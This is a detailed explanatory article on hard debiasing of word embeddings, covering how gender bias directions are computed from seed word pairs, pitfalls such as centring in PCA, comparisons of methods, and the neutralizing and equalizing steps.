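# Hard debiasing of word embeddings: how bias directions are built from seed words and whether removing them removes bias

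## Word embeddings and the gender associations found in them

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Programs that rank web pages, classify reviews or sort CVs use these vectors to represent word meaning. The vectors also reflect how the people who wrote the text used words. In widely used embeddings, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", while "architect" is closer to "he". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced hard debiasing, a method for removing such associations from vectors after training.

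The method starts from a few pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". It uses these seed words to find one direction in the vector space, then removes the part of every neutral word's vector that lies along that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that this greatly reduced bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that it only hid most of the bias, because the direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. Evaluating these claims requires understanding how the vectors are made and what a direction in them can represent.

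### Learning vectors from co-occurrence

Two programs produced most of the vectors in this literature. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) developed the older one, word2vec, at Google and described it in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One version of word2vec predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. The other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. In both versions, training adjusts the vectors in small steps to improve the predictions.

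Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would cost too much, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave skip-gram an easier task, negative sampling. For each real pair of word and neighbour, the program draws k random words (two to five are enough for a large corpus) and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. If v is the word's vector, c the neighbour's and n₁ to nₖ those of the random words, training maximizes

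log σ(c · v) + log σ(−n₁ · v) + … + log σ(−nₖ · v)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the dot is the inner product, explained below. The first term pulls a word towards the contexts it occurs in, and the others push it away from the rest. Words that keep similar company therefore end up with similar vectors, even if they never stand side by side.

The other program, GloVe, works from a table of counts for the whole corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water" and "fashion", which do not separate the two, the ratio was close to one. Since ratios pick out what distinguishes a pair of words, GloVe fits its vectors so that differences between them reproduce the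 logarithms of those ratios:

(ice − steam) · c ≈ log [ P(c | ice) / P(c | steam) ]

Here c stands for a context word and, on the left, for its vector. If "she" and "he" replace "ice" and "steam", the difference vector scores each context word by how much more often it appears near "she" than near "he", which is much of the idea behind a gender direction.

### Length, angle and projection

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale every word vector to length one, so the inner product equals the cosine, and a higher cosine always means a smaller distance.

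In a simplified embedding with two dimensions, suppose the direction g = (1, 0) stands for gender, with "she" on the positive side. The vectors for "nurse", (0.6, 0.8), and "surgeon", (−0.6, 0.8), both have length one, and their cosine is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28. The inner product of "nurse" with g is 0.6, so its projection on g, the part of the vector that lies along that direction, is (0.6, 0). Subtracting the projection leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length one gives (0, 1). The same steps also turn "surgeon" into (0, 1), which makes the two words identical. In a real embedding with 300 dimensions, they would not become identical, because they can still differ in the other 299. Some of those differences may also be related to gender.

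### Analogies and the idea of a gender direction

Work on analogies gave researchers reason to expect a gender direction in word embeddings. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, showed that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", one computes king − man + woman and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result, which is "queen". The word2vec version of the test excludes the three words in the question from the search, which matters when analogies are later used as evidence of bias. The method often failed. The first vectors answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogies correctly, and skip-gram later reached 55% on questions about meaning, with synonyms counted as errors.

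Rearranging the king and queen example gives king − queen ≈ man − woman. If roughly the same offset also separates "brother" from "sister" and "uncle" from "aunt", then gender can be treated as a single direction in the space. Every word has some position along that direction, including words like "nurse" that have no counterpart of the other gender.

For years it was unclear why this arithmetic works. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. In their model, each word is a list of two-valued attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine), and each attribute independently influences which words appear nearby. The logarithm of the ratio between two words' actual and chance co-occurrence rates is then a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors built from these logarithms depend linearly on the attributes, so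 changing one attribute shifts any word's vector by the same amount. The analogies hold exactly in this idealized model and approximately in Wikipedia text.

The same theory explains the earlier observation that the analogies persist even after removing co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen", from the data. The gender offset must therefore depend on how those words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary, which is a first hint that gender information is widely spread. However, the model fits "king" and "queen" better than "nurse". It allows only two values per attribute, so it has no obvious place for a word that is neutral by definition but is associated with one gender in use.

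Real offsets point in only roughly the same direction, so a method that needs a single direction has to combine several offsets. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). Given a set of vectors, PCA finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first component, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to it, and so on. It also gives the share of the total variation that each component accounts for. If the vectors form a long, thin cloud, the first component runs along its length and accounts for most of the variation, but if the cloud is round, no component stands out. Researchers also use the first two components to plot high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions.

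### What Schmidt and Bolukbasi found

*Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015), a blog post on gendered language for digital humanities scholars, was an early attempt to remove gender from an embedding. Schmidt trained 500-dimensional word2vec vectors on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors, then removed each word vector's components along he − she and man − woman. Before the removal, the twenty nearest neighbours of "she" included "lady", "bubbly", "ditzy" and "teacher". Afterwards, those four were no longer in the top twenty, which now included "he", "his", "guy" and "professor". "Guy" rose from 1,826th nearest to about sixth.

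Schmidt wanted to see what the network of meanings would look like without patterns that map onto gender, not to repair a product. He used the altered space to find "gendered synonyms", words that become each other's closest match once gender is removed. The pairs included "uncle" and "aunt", but also "genius" and "goddess", "surgeon" and "nurse", and "philosopher" and "sociologist".

Bolukbasi and colleagues independently studied a more consequential set of embeddings, the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on Google News and released to the public. The full set covers 3 million words and phrases, each represented by 300 numbers. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries and kept the 26,377 that were in lower case and under 20 characters. They then projected the vectors for occupation names onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse, receptionist,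 librarian, socialite and hairdresser were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect were at the "he" end.

Two comparisons suggest that this ordering was not due to chance. Occupations had similar positions in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages and in the news vectors (a rank correlation of 0.81), so neither news text nor word2vec was the sole cause. The positions also agreed with the judgements of American crowd workers, ten per occupation, about which jobs are stereotypically male or female. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this correlation of 0.51 strong, though it leaves considerable disagreement.

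"Male nurse" appears several times more often in text than "female nurse", because writers tend not to mention the gender readers expect. Counting adjacent words would therefore make "nurse" look masculine, whereas the embedding, which draws on all the contexts in which each word appears, places it on the female side.

The paper's title and its most quoted evidence come from analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched for pairs of words that lie fairly close together and whose difference runs nearly parallel to she − he, then showed 150 of them to crowd workers. At least half of the ten workers judged 72 pairs appropriate to gender, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), presented at a workshop a little earlier, reported a larger test of 1,000 pairs,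 in which workers marked 21% as stereotyped and 32% as nonsense. The search can produce nonsense because it returns a pair whether or not a sensible one exists.

Schmidt had removed gender from every word, including pronouns. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a more selective method that would reduce bias while keeping the vectors useful. Reducing bias meant that a neutral word such as "nurse" should end up equally far from "he" and "she", and that associations among neutral words that arise from gender should weaken. For example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. Keeping the vectors useful meant that words about fashion should still lie near one another, and that "father", a gender-specific word (one that is gendered by definition), should stay close to "man".

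### The Word Embedding Association Test

In the same summer a second group published a measure that later studies of debiasing rely on heavily. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine. It compares two sets of target words (X and Y) by how close they lie to two sets of attribute words (A and B). Each target word w receives a score:

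s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = [ average of s over X − average of s over Y ] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The effect size can be at most 2. In one test, X contained eight male first names (John, Paul, Mike and so on) and Y contained eight female ones (Amy, Joan, Lisa and so on). A contained eight career words, such as "salary" and "office", and B contained eight family words, such as "home" and "wedding". The score for "Amy" is its average closeness to the career words minus its average closeness to the family words. In GloVe vectors trained on web text, the effect size was 1.81. To check whether chance could produce such a gap between the two sets of names, the test regroups the sixteen names into two sets of eight in all 12,870 possible ways and counts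 how often the gap is larger. Fewer than one in a thousand regroupings produced a larger gap.

The same experiment on 38,797 people had given an effect size of 0.72, but the two numbers are not comparable because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against interpreting WEAT results like those of a psychological study.

### What "bias" can mean

Using a related score, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also compared 50 occupation words with American labour statistics. The strength of a word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job. This suggests that the associations largely reflect the real share of women in each job accurately. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) uses this property to trace how stereotypes in the United States changed, with embeddings of a century of text checked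 against census data. Debiased vectors would be useless for tracing these changes.

"Bias" may mean only a statistical association. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use the word this way, for prior information that any learner needs, and call the harmful cases "prejudice". They argue that only an association's consequences show it to be harmful, so no algorithm can identify prejudice from the vectors alone. Their paper appeared in *Science* in 2017 under a milder title, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, with the authors listed as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan.

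Bolukbasi and colleagues use the narrower notion of a stereotype, which they define as a bias widely held among a group of people, so they asked crowd workers to judge their results. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, Schmidt (2016) compared the two papers and found that Bolukbasi and colleagues assume that "if you can name a prejudice, you can also make it disappear" with linear algebra. Schmidt was not convinced by this assumption, or by the opposing view that engineers should consult ethicists before changing an embedding, which Schmidt argued would in practice mean telling them to do nothing.

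Bias can also mean a harm to someone. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them on embeddings. They separated allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or repeats stereotypes about it. Deleting a direction acts on associations, and showing that it prevents either kind of harm takes separate evidence. Little such evidence existed, although thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues found that work on embeddings was especially likely to invoke later effects that nobody had measured, and they quoted the founding paper on hard debiasing as an example. That paper illustrated harm mainly with a hypothetical search engine that ranks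 John's page above Mary's in a query for computer science students.

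## How a bias direction is computed from seed words

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations using one difference, she − he. For debiasing, they wanted an estimate that depended less on the peculiarities of two words, so they combined ten defining pairs: she–he, her–his, herself–himself, woman–man, girl–boy, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, female–male and Mary–John.

The researchers checked the pairs against people's judgement. Crowd workers suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers kept the 50 female and 50 male words suggested most often in each list, then used each pair as a simple classifier. With she–he, for example, a word counts as female if its vector lies closer to "she" than to "he". This pair classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped words correctly.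 The lowest score on each list was 75%, for Mary–John on the definitional words and female–male on the stereotyped words.

The seed pairs sorted stereotyped words by gender almost as well as they sorted words that are gendered by definition. A direction built from these pairs therefore cannot separate the two groups, and the method needs a separate list of gender-specific words that should keep their gender component.

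### From ten pairs to one direction

The procedure begins by averaging the two vectors of each pair and subtracting the average from both. "Mother" and "father" have much in common, such as parenthood, and the average holds what they share. Half the difference between them remains, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

mother − μ = ½ (mother − father)

father − μ = −½ (mother − father)

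Ten pairs give twenty of these half-vectors, which go into a matrix C:

C = Σᵢ (1/|Dᵢ|) Σ (w − μᵢ)(w − μᵢ)ᵀ

Here Dᵢ is the i-th defining set, μᵢ is its average, |Dᵢ| is the number of words in it, and the inner sum runs over those words. Each product (w − μᵢ)(w − μᵢ)ᵀ is a square table, 300 by 300 in the Google News embedding, of the products of all pairs of entries in the centred vector w − μᵢ, including each entry with itself. If every defining set is a pair and dᵢ is the difference between the two word vectors in pair i, the formula simplifies to C = ¼ Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ.

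The bias direction g is the top eigenvector of C, the unit vector that makes this sum as large as possible:

(g · d₁)² + (g · d₂)² + … + (g · d₁₀)²

In other words, g is the direction along which the sum of the squared gaps between paired words is largest. Because the gaps are squared, mother − father and father − mother give the same result, and a pair with twice the gap counts four times as much. The sign of g is arbitrary, since g and −g give the same sum. The Python library Responsibly, which reimplements the method, compares g with she − he and flips it if necessary so that "she" is always at the positive end.

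Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, proved that this procedure is PCA on the centred words. They stack the half-vectors as the rows of a matrix W. Setting |Dᵢ| = 2 in the definition then gives C = ½ WᵀW. The rows of W sum to zero because the two words of a pair add up to 2μ and the method subtracts μ from each. WᵀW is therefore the covariance matrix of the rows, up to a constant factor. That factor doesn't change the eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors of C are the ones PCA finds. Bolukbasi and colleagues had mentioned the connection only in passing, but Vargas and Cotterell needed the proof to build a non-linear version of the method.

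### Why the pairs disagree

The vector differences between paired female and male words are not parallel, so one pair is not enough to define a gender direction. Every pair would have the same difference if "grandmother" were simply "wise" plus "gal", "grandfather" were "wise" plus "guy", and other pairs followed the same pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues present this picture as a caricature and give three reasons why real differences vary. First, many words have several senses. "Man" can be an exclamation, a verb or a word for people in general, and one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. Second, pairs carry associations beyond gender. Third, any corpus is a finite sample, so chance affects the counts behind each vector.

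Responsibly's *Demo* lists where each seed word falls on the direction computed from the Google News vectors. The gaps between partners, and each pair's share of the sum of squared gaps, follow from those positions:

| Pair | Female word | Male word | Gap | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she–he | 0.47 | −0.36 | 0.83 | 19% |
| her–his | 0.45 | −0.33 | 0.78 | 17% |
| herself–himself | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.76 | 16% |
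| gal–guy | 0.40 | −0.33 | 0.73 | 15% |
| woman–man | 0.34 | −0.22 | 0.56 | 9% |
| Mary–John | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 8% |
| mother–father | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 6% |
| daughter–son | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.41 | 5% |
| girl–boy | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 4% |
| female–male | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1% |

The three pronoun pairs contribute just over half of the sum, and the most explicit pair, female–male, contributes almost nothing. "Male" even lies on the female side. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed this and guessed that phrases such as "male nurse" might be responsible. The direction therefore mainly reflects pronouns, with some influence from the other pairs, rather than weighting all ten pairs equally.

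### Differences or half-vectors

The 2016 paper describes the calculation in two ways that can give different results. In the main text, Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they computed the principal components of the ten difference vectors, but their formal algorithm and released code use the half-vectors, two per pair. Responsibly's source code also uses the half-vectors and includes the comment "There is a mistake in the article" next to that step.

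The discrepancy matters because standard PCA software first subtracts the average of its inputs. This doesn't change the half-vectors, which already average to zero. But if every pair has the female word first, the average of the ten differences is roughly the gender offset itself, so subtracting it removes what the calculation is meant to find.

Three made-up differences show the effect. Suppose the first coordinate is gender and the pairs differ by

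(1, 0.2, 0), (1, −0.2, 0) and (1, 0, 0.3).

All three agree on the first coordinate and disagree slightly on the others. Their average is (1, 0, 0.1). Without centring, as with the matrix C, the top component is about (0.995, 0, 0.10), which is nearly the direction of the average. Ordinary PCA first subtracts the average and works with what is left:

(0, 0.2, −0.1), (0, −0.2, −0.1) and (0, 0, 0.2).

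The top principal component of these vectors is (0, 1, 0), the direction along which the pairs disagree most. It contains no gender, so neutralizing words along it would leave their gender component unchanged.

The usual check would not catch this mistake. Responsibly raises an error if the first component accounts for less than half of the variation, but the wrong component in this example accounts for 57% of what remains after centring, so it would pass. The result also depends on the order of the words within a pair, which is not a property of the embedding. If the second pair is reversed to (−1, 0.2, 0), the average no longer cancels the gender coordinate, and ordinary PCA returns about (0.996, −0.05, 0.08), which is close to the right answer.

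Some later researchers explicitly avoided the problem. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) puts the differences side by side in a matrix and takes its top singular vector without centring. This gives the same direction as C does. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a tool for visualizing debiasing, notes that differences need no centring.

Other papers repeat the ambiguous wording. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) describes the direction as the first component of several pairs' individual directions, and the subspace as the components of the centred words, but does not mention that the two can differ. *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (2022) treats them as separate methods and uses both. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) takes differences between male and female words and assumes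 that they average to zero across pairs. If all the pairs are written in the same order, this is true only when they share no gender offset.

### What normalization changes

Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale every word vector to length one before subtracting. Suppose that "she" is (0.3, 1) and "he" is (−0.6, 2), where the first coordinate is gender and the second is everything the two words share. Relative to their lengths, the vectors have equal and opposite gender components, but "he" is twice as long. Subtracting "he" from "she" without rescaling gives (0.9, −1), whose larger component is unrelated to gender. After rescaling, the difference is about (0.57, 0), which lies entirely along the gender coordinate.

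Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, nevertheless argue against rescaling. A vector's length contains information about the word's frequency, and the co-occurrence statistics behind an embedding cannot necessarily be recovered from rescaled vectors. Dev and Phillips also advise against it. Rescaling can give a cleaner direction when the vectors in a pair differ in length, as in the example above, but it breaks the link to corpus statistics that Ethayarajh and colleagues rely on in their proofs.

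Rescaling can also happen after the subtraction. Bolukbasi and colleagues state in the caption to their chart of explained variance that they rescaled each difference to length one. Neither their algorithm nor Responsibly's version of their code includes this step. It gives pairs with short differences the same total weight as pairs with long ones, so the chart does not describe exactly the calculation that produces g.

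### One pair, or two averages

The simplest construction uses a single pair, with ‖ ‖ standing for the length of a vector:

g = (she − he) / ‖she − he‖

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose these two words for their early comparisons because both are frequent and have few other senses. A single pair also has the clearest interpretation. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that in an idealized skip-gram embedding, one that reproduces the corpus statistics without error, a word's inner product with this g is proportional to

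log [ P(word | she) / P(word | he) ]

which is the same kind of ratio that GloVe is built on. The price is that every oddity of the two words enters the direction.

Another construction averages all the female seed words, averages all the male ones, and subtracts:

g = (f̄ − m̄) / ‖f̄ − m̄‖

Rathore and colleagues call this the 2-means method. The words need not be paired, so the two sets can differ in size. If the words are paired, f̄ − m̄ is the average of the pair differences, and in the three-pair example it gives almost the same direction as C. Entering a pair backwards cancels part of the average but doesn't change C. If words are matched with the wrong partners, the average stays the same but C changes. In the reproduction study *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), however, shuffled gender pairs still gave a subspace whose top words were related to gender.

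Because first names have no natural partners, Dev and Phillips use the difference of averages for them. They took ten common male names (John, William, George and so on) and ten female ones (Mary, Victoria, Carolina and so on), leaving out ambiguous names such as Hope. In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, the resulting direction had an inner product of 0.809 with the one from word pairs, an angle of about 36 degrees. The two directions clearly overlap, but removing one would leave much of the other.

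Responsibly offers a variant that adds the vectors in each group, rescales both sums to length one, and then subtracts one from the other. The rescaling prevents a group with longer vectors or more words from dominating the difference.

### Principal components of the words themselves

PCA can also be applied directly to the seed words. The method that Rathore and colleagues call PCA puts "man", "woman", "brother", "sister", "he" and "she" in a single list and takes the first component. It needs no pairs or labels, but it finds gender only if gender is the largest difference among the words. If the difference between pronouns and family words is larger, the first component will represent that instead. Subtracting each pair's average, as the 2016 procedure does, removes this risk, because "brother" and "sister" are both family words and the subtraction takes out what they share.

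A reader who knows only that the method "applies PCA to seed words" might try something else again, taking the first component u of each set separately and subtracting:

g = (u_female − u_male) / ‖u_female − u_male‖

Neither Bolukbasi and colleagues, nor Dev and Phillips, nor Rathore and colleagues do this, and a small example shows why it is unreliable. Let the three coordinates stand for gender, family and what all the seed words share:

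| Word | Gender | Family | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| she | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| father | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| he | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |

With centring, PCA subtracts the average female vector, (1, 0, 2), from "mother" and "she". This removes gender, since both words have the same amount of it. Only the family coordinate still varies, so the first component of the female set is (0, 1, 0) or (0, −1, 0), and the same is true of the male set. The difference between the two components is zero if their signs agree, which leaves no bias direction, and points along the family coordinate if they disagree.

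Without centring, each first component points along its set's average. The female component is about (0.45, 0, 0.89) and the male component about (−0.45, 0, 0.89), so their difference is the gender direction. But PCA returns components with arbitrary signs. If the software returns the male component as (0.45, 0, −0.89), the difference points along (0, 0, 1), which is the direction the four words share. Flipping any component that points away from its set's average fixes this. The result is then approximately the difference of two rescaled averages, which is easier to compute without PCA.

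### Keeping every difference

All the constructions so far reduce the seed words to one direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues also consider keeping everything, with the bias subspace

B = span{x − y, for every defining pair (x, y)}

The span contains every vector made by scaling and adding the differences. Ten pairs give a span of at most ten dimensions. The signs and lengths of the differences don't affect the span, so they don't need to be centred or weighted. Schmidt's removal of both he − she and man − woman was close to a two-pair version of this method. Ethayarajh and colleagues prefer the span because they need it to prove that debiasing works for the defining pairs, a guarantee about what remains after removal.

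The drawback is that the span also includes what the pairs do not share. In the earlier example, the differences (1, 0.2, 0), (1, −0.2, 0) and (1, 0, 0.3) together span all three dimensions, so removing the span would reduce every word vector to zero. Removing ten dimensions out of 300 loses much less, but those ten also include the other senses of "man" and chance patterns in the corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues go back to using only the first component for RIPA, their own measure of association, because the sign of a word's position along one direction shows which gender the word leans towards, and a projection onto several dimensions has no such sign.

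### Comparisons of the constructions

Rathore and colleagues compared several ways of constructing a bias direction, using first names as seed words. They removed each direction from a GloVe embedding and tested the result. They also proposed their own construction, which starts from the two averages and moves each towards one seed word at a time, by the fraction that gives the lowest WEAT score after the direction is removed.

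The scores came from three tests. The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) measured how similarly the average male vector and the average female vector rank occupations, where 1 means identical rankings. WEAT measured associations between gendered words and adjectives, where 0 means no association. In the third test, a system judged whether a sentence about a doctor, for example, implied or contradicted the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correct answer was always neither, so the score was the share of neutral judgements.

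| Construction | ECT | WEAT | Share judged neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.773 | 1.587 | 0.297 |
| PCA of one list of words | 0.905 | 1.170 | 0.346 |
| Difference of averages | 0.912 | 1.102 | 0.379 |
| Direction from a classifier | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.383 |
| Averages adjusted using WEAT | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.386 |

The adjusted averages did best on all three tests, but two of the columns are weaker evidence than they seem. Rathore and colleagues tuned their construction on WEAT, and the final comparison uses the same kind of test with some of the words changed. ECT favours the difference of averages by design. If the seeds were the test's own words, removing f̄ − m̄ would make the two averages identical, so they would rank every occupation alike and the method would score a perfect 1. The third column is the most independent, and there the last three constructions are within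 0.007 of each other. The comparison also leaves out the 2016 construction, because it needs pairs of words and first names do not come in pairs.

Dev and Phillips compared the direction from word pairs with the direction from names and concluded that names often work better. In their ECT results, however, each direction did best when tested on the kind of word that defined it. When ECT used gendered word pairs, removing the pair direction gave a score of 0.996 and removing the name direction gave 0.943. When ECT used names, the scores were 0.935 for the pair direction and 0.999 for the name direction. The WEAT scores for the two directions were nearly the same, at 1.233 and 1.219.

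### How many components to keep

For ten pairs, the matrix C has up to ten components, and g is the first. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow any number k of components, which together form the bias subspace B, but for gender they set k = 1 because the first component explained most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any other. For comparison, they drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The first component of the random vectors also explained somewhat more variance than the second, but the shares declined gradually.

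In Responsibly's version of the calculation, the first component accounts for 60.5% of the variation in the Google News vectors, the second for 12.7% and the third for 9.9%. In an embedding made with fastText, a successor to word2vec that also uses parts of words, the first three account for 53.1%, 18.4% and 9.0%. A 2026 paper reports newer figures, which are relevant to whether to remove more than one direction.

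The 60.5% share is the average squared cosine between the seed-pair differences and g, with longer differences counting for more. It does not measure how much of the vocabulary's gender information g holds. The typical cosine is about 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees, so even the pair differences that define g are not especially well aligned with it. The remaining 39.5% is partly noise and word senses, but some of it may be gender that takes a different form in different pairs.

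Dev and Phillips also looked for a dominant direction by projecting their whole vocabulary of 100,000 words onto the span of ten pair differences and measuring how the words spread out within it. The first singular value was almost twice the second, and the rest fell slowly, so they concluded that there is roughly one important gender direction. In the main text, they define the bias direction as the top singular vector of the differences. In a supplement, they define it by the projection calculation instead, which gives a different result because it also depends on how the rest of the vocabulary is distributed.

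The control experiments make this evidence less clear. Pairs of two random words produced no marked drop after the first component, and neither did random vectors. But pairs of one gendered word and one random word, such as "chair" and "woman", produced a drop, though a smaller one. Badly matched pairs can therefore produce a dominant component, so finding one does not show that the pairs isolate gender.

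### Attributes with more than two groups

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their algorithm for sets of words, not only pairs, so that it could cover race or religion, but tried it only on gender. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, carried out the extension. A defining set now has one word per group, for example "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". As before, one subtracts the set's average from each word, pools the results from all the sets and keeps the first k components:

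B = first k components of PCA on { w − μᵢ, for every word w in every set Dᵢ }

The sets can differ in size. Unlike the formula for the matrix C, this formula does not divide by |Dᵢ|, so a set with more words has more influence.

With three groups, the choice of k matters more than it does for gender. Two centred words always lie on a line, but three generally form a triangle, which takes two dimensions. Suppose the groups lie at equal distances from one another, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The spread is then the same in every direction, so PCA can return any direction as the first component. If it returns (1, 0), the second and third groups both have position −0.5 along it, and removing that direction leaves the difference between them unchanged. Manzini and colleagues suggest choosing k by inspecting the eigenvalues or setting a threshold.

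They also acknowledge that a subspace for three groups is harder to interpret than a gender direction, which has female words at one end and male words at the other. The subspace has no such ends, so one can measure how far a word extends into it but cannot easily tell which group the word leans towards.

Manzini and colleagues tested the subspaces on word2vec embeddings trained on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. They measured the average cosine distance between words for the groups and words for stereotypes about them, where 1 means no similarity. Hard debiasing raised this distance from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. The change for race was the least certain, with a p-value of 0.03. Because the measure averages over all groups, it can rise even if one group remains closer to a stereotype than the others. Manzini and colleagues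 caution that their word lists, which came from American research, may not suit other countries.

Dev and Phillips computed a separate direction for each pair of name groups instead of one subspace for several groups, again by subtracting one average name vector from another. They contrasted Hispanic with European American names, African American with European American names, and names common in the early 1900s with more recent ones. They computed each direction from half of the names and ran WEAT on the other half, so that no name was used for both. Removing the direction reduced the association with pleasant and unpleasant words from 1.803 to 0.425 for African American names and from 1.461 to 0.480 for Hispanic names, but only from 0.915 to 0.704 for age.

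The result for race is stronger evidence than a test on the seed words would be, because the direction also held for names that were not used to define it. But Dev and Phillips found that first names carry information about age as well as gender and ethnicity, so a direction computed from two lists of names includes any other difference between the lists. The words nearest their Hispanic direction included "latino" and "hispanic", but also "drugs" and "illegal".

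WEFE's *Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, a guide to another Python library for measuring and reducing bias, describes one routine for attributes with two groups and another for attributes with more. For gender, it gives the same ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose in 2016.

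## How hard debiasing changes the word vectors

Hard debiasing uses the bias direction g to change the word vectors in two steps. Neutralizing removes the component along g from the vectors of words such as "nurse". Equalizing makes the two vectors of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except for opposite components along g. Words on the gender-specific list that aren't in such a pair, like "widow", keep their original vectors.

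### Neutralizing

The projection of a word vector w on the bias direction is w_B = (w · g) g. If the bias subspace has several directions, w_B is the sum of the projections on each of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues give every neutral word the new vector

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

The subtraction leaves only the part of the vector that is perpendicular to g, and the division restores its length to one. In a three-dimensional version of the earlier example, with g = (1, 0, 0), "nurse" moves from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 1, 0).

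Real gender components are much smaller. For occupation names in the Google News vectors, their average size is 0.073, according to Responsibly. Removing a component of that size shortens a vector by less than 0.3%, so rescaling makes little difference to most words.

A neutralized word can still be closer to one word of a pair than to the other. Suppose that "babysit" is (0, 0, 1) after neutralizing, "grandmother" is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "grandfather" is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.866). The inner product of "babysit" is 0.80 with "grandmother" and 0.87 with "grandfather", because their vectors also differ in the second and third coordinates. In the real vectors, "babysit" was instead much closer to "grandmother", by a wider margin than for other gender pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues regard this as a bias specific to "grandmother" that removing g from "babysit" does not fully correct.

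### Equalizing

Equalizing deals with the remaining differences. For a pair of words, or a larger set, let μ be the average of their vectors and let ν = μ − μ_B be the part of that average perpendicular to the bias direction. Each word w in the set then becomes

w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

The first term, ν, is the same for every word in the set, so all differences outside the bias subspace disappear. The fraction at the end is a vector of length one. With a single bias direction, it equals g for the word on one side of the pair's midpoint and −g for the word on the other. The square root scales the gender component so that the whole vector has length one.

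In the example, the average of "grandmother" and "grandfather" is (0.1, 0.15, 0.833). Removing its component along g leaves ν = (0, 0.15, 0.833), which has a squared length of 0.716. For the new vectors to have length 1, their gender components must have size √(1 − 0.716) ≈ 0.53. "Grandmother" is 0.5 above the midpoint along g and "grandfather" is the same distance below it, so the new vectors are (0.53, 0.15, 0.83) and (−0.53, 0.15, 0.83).

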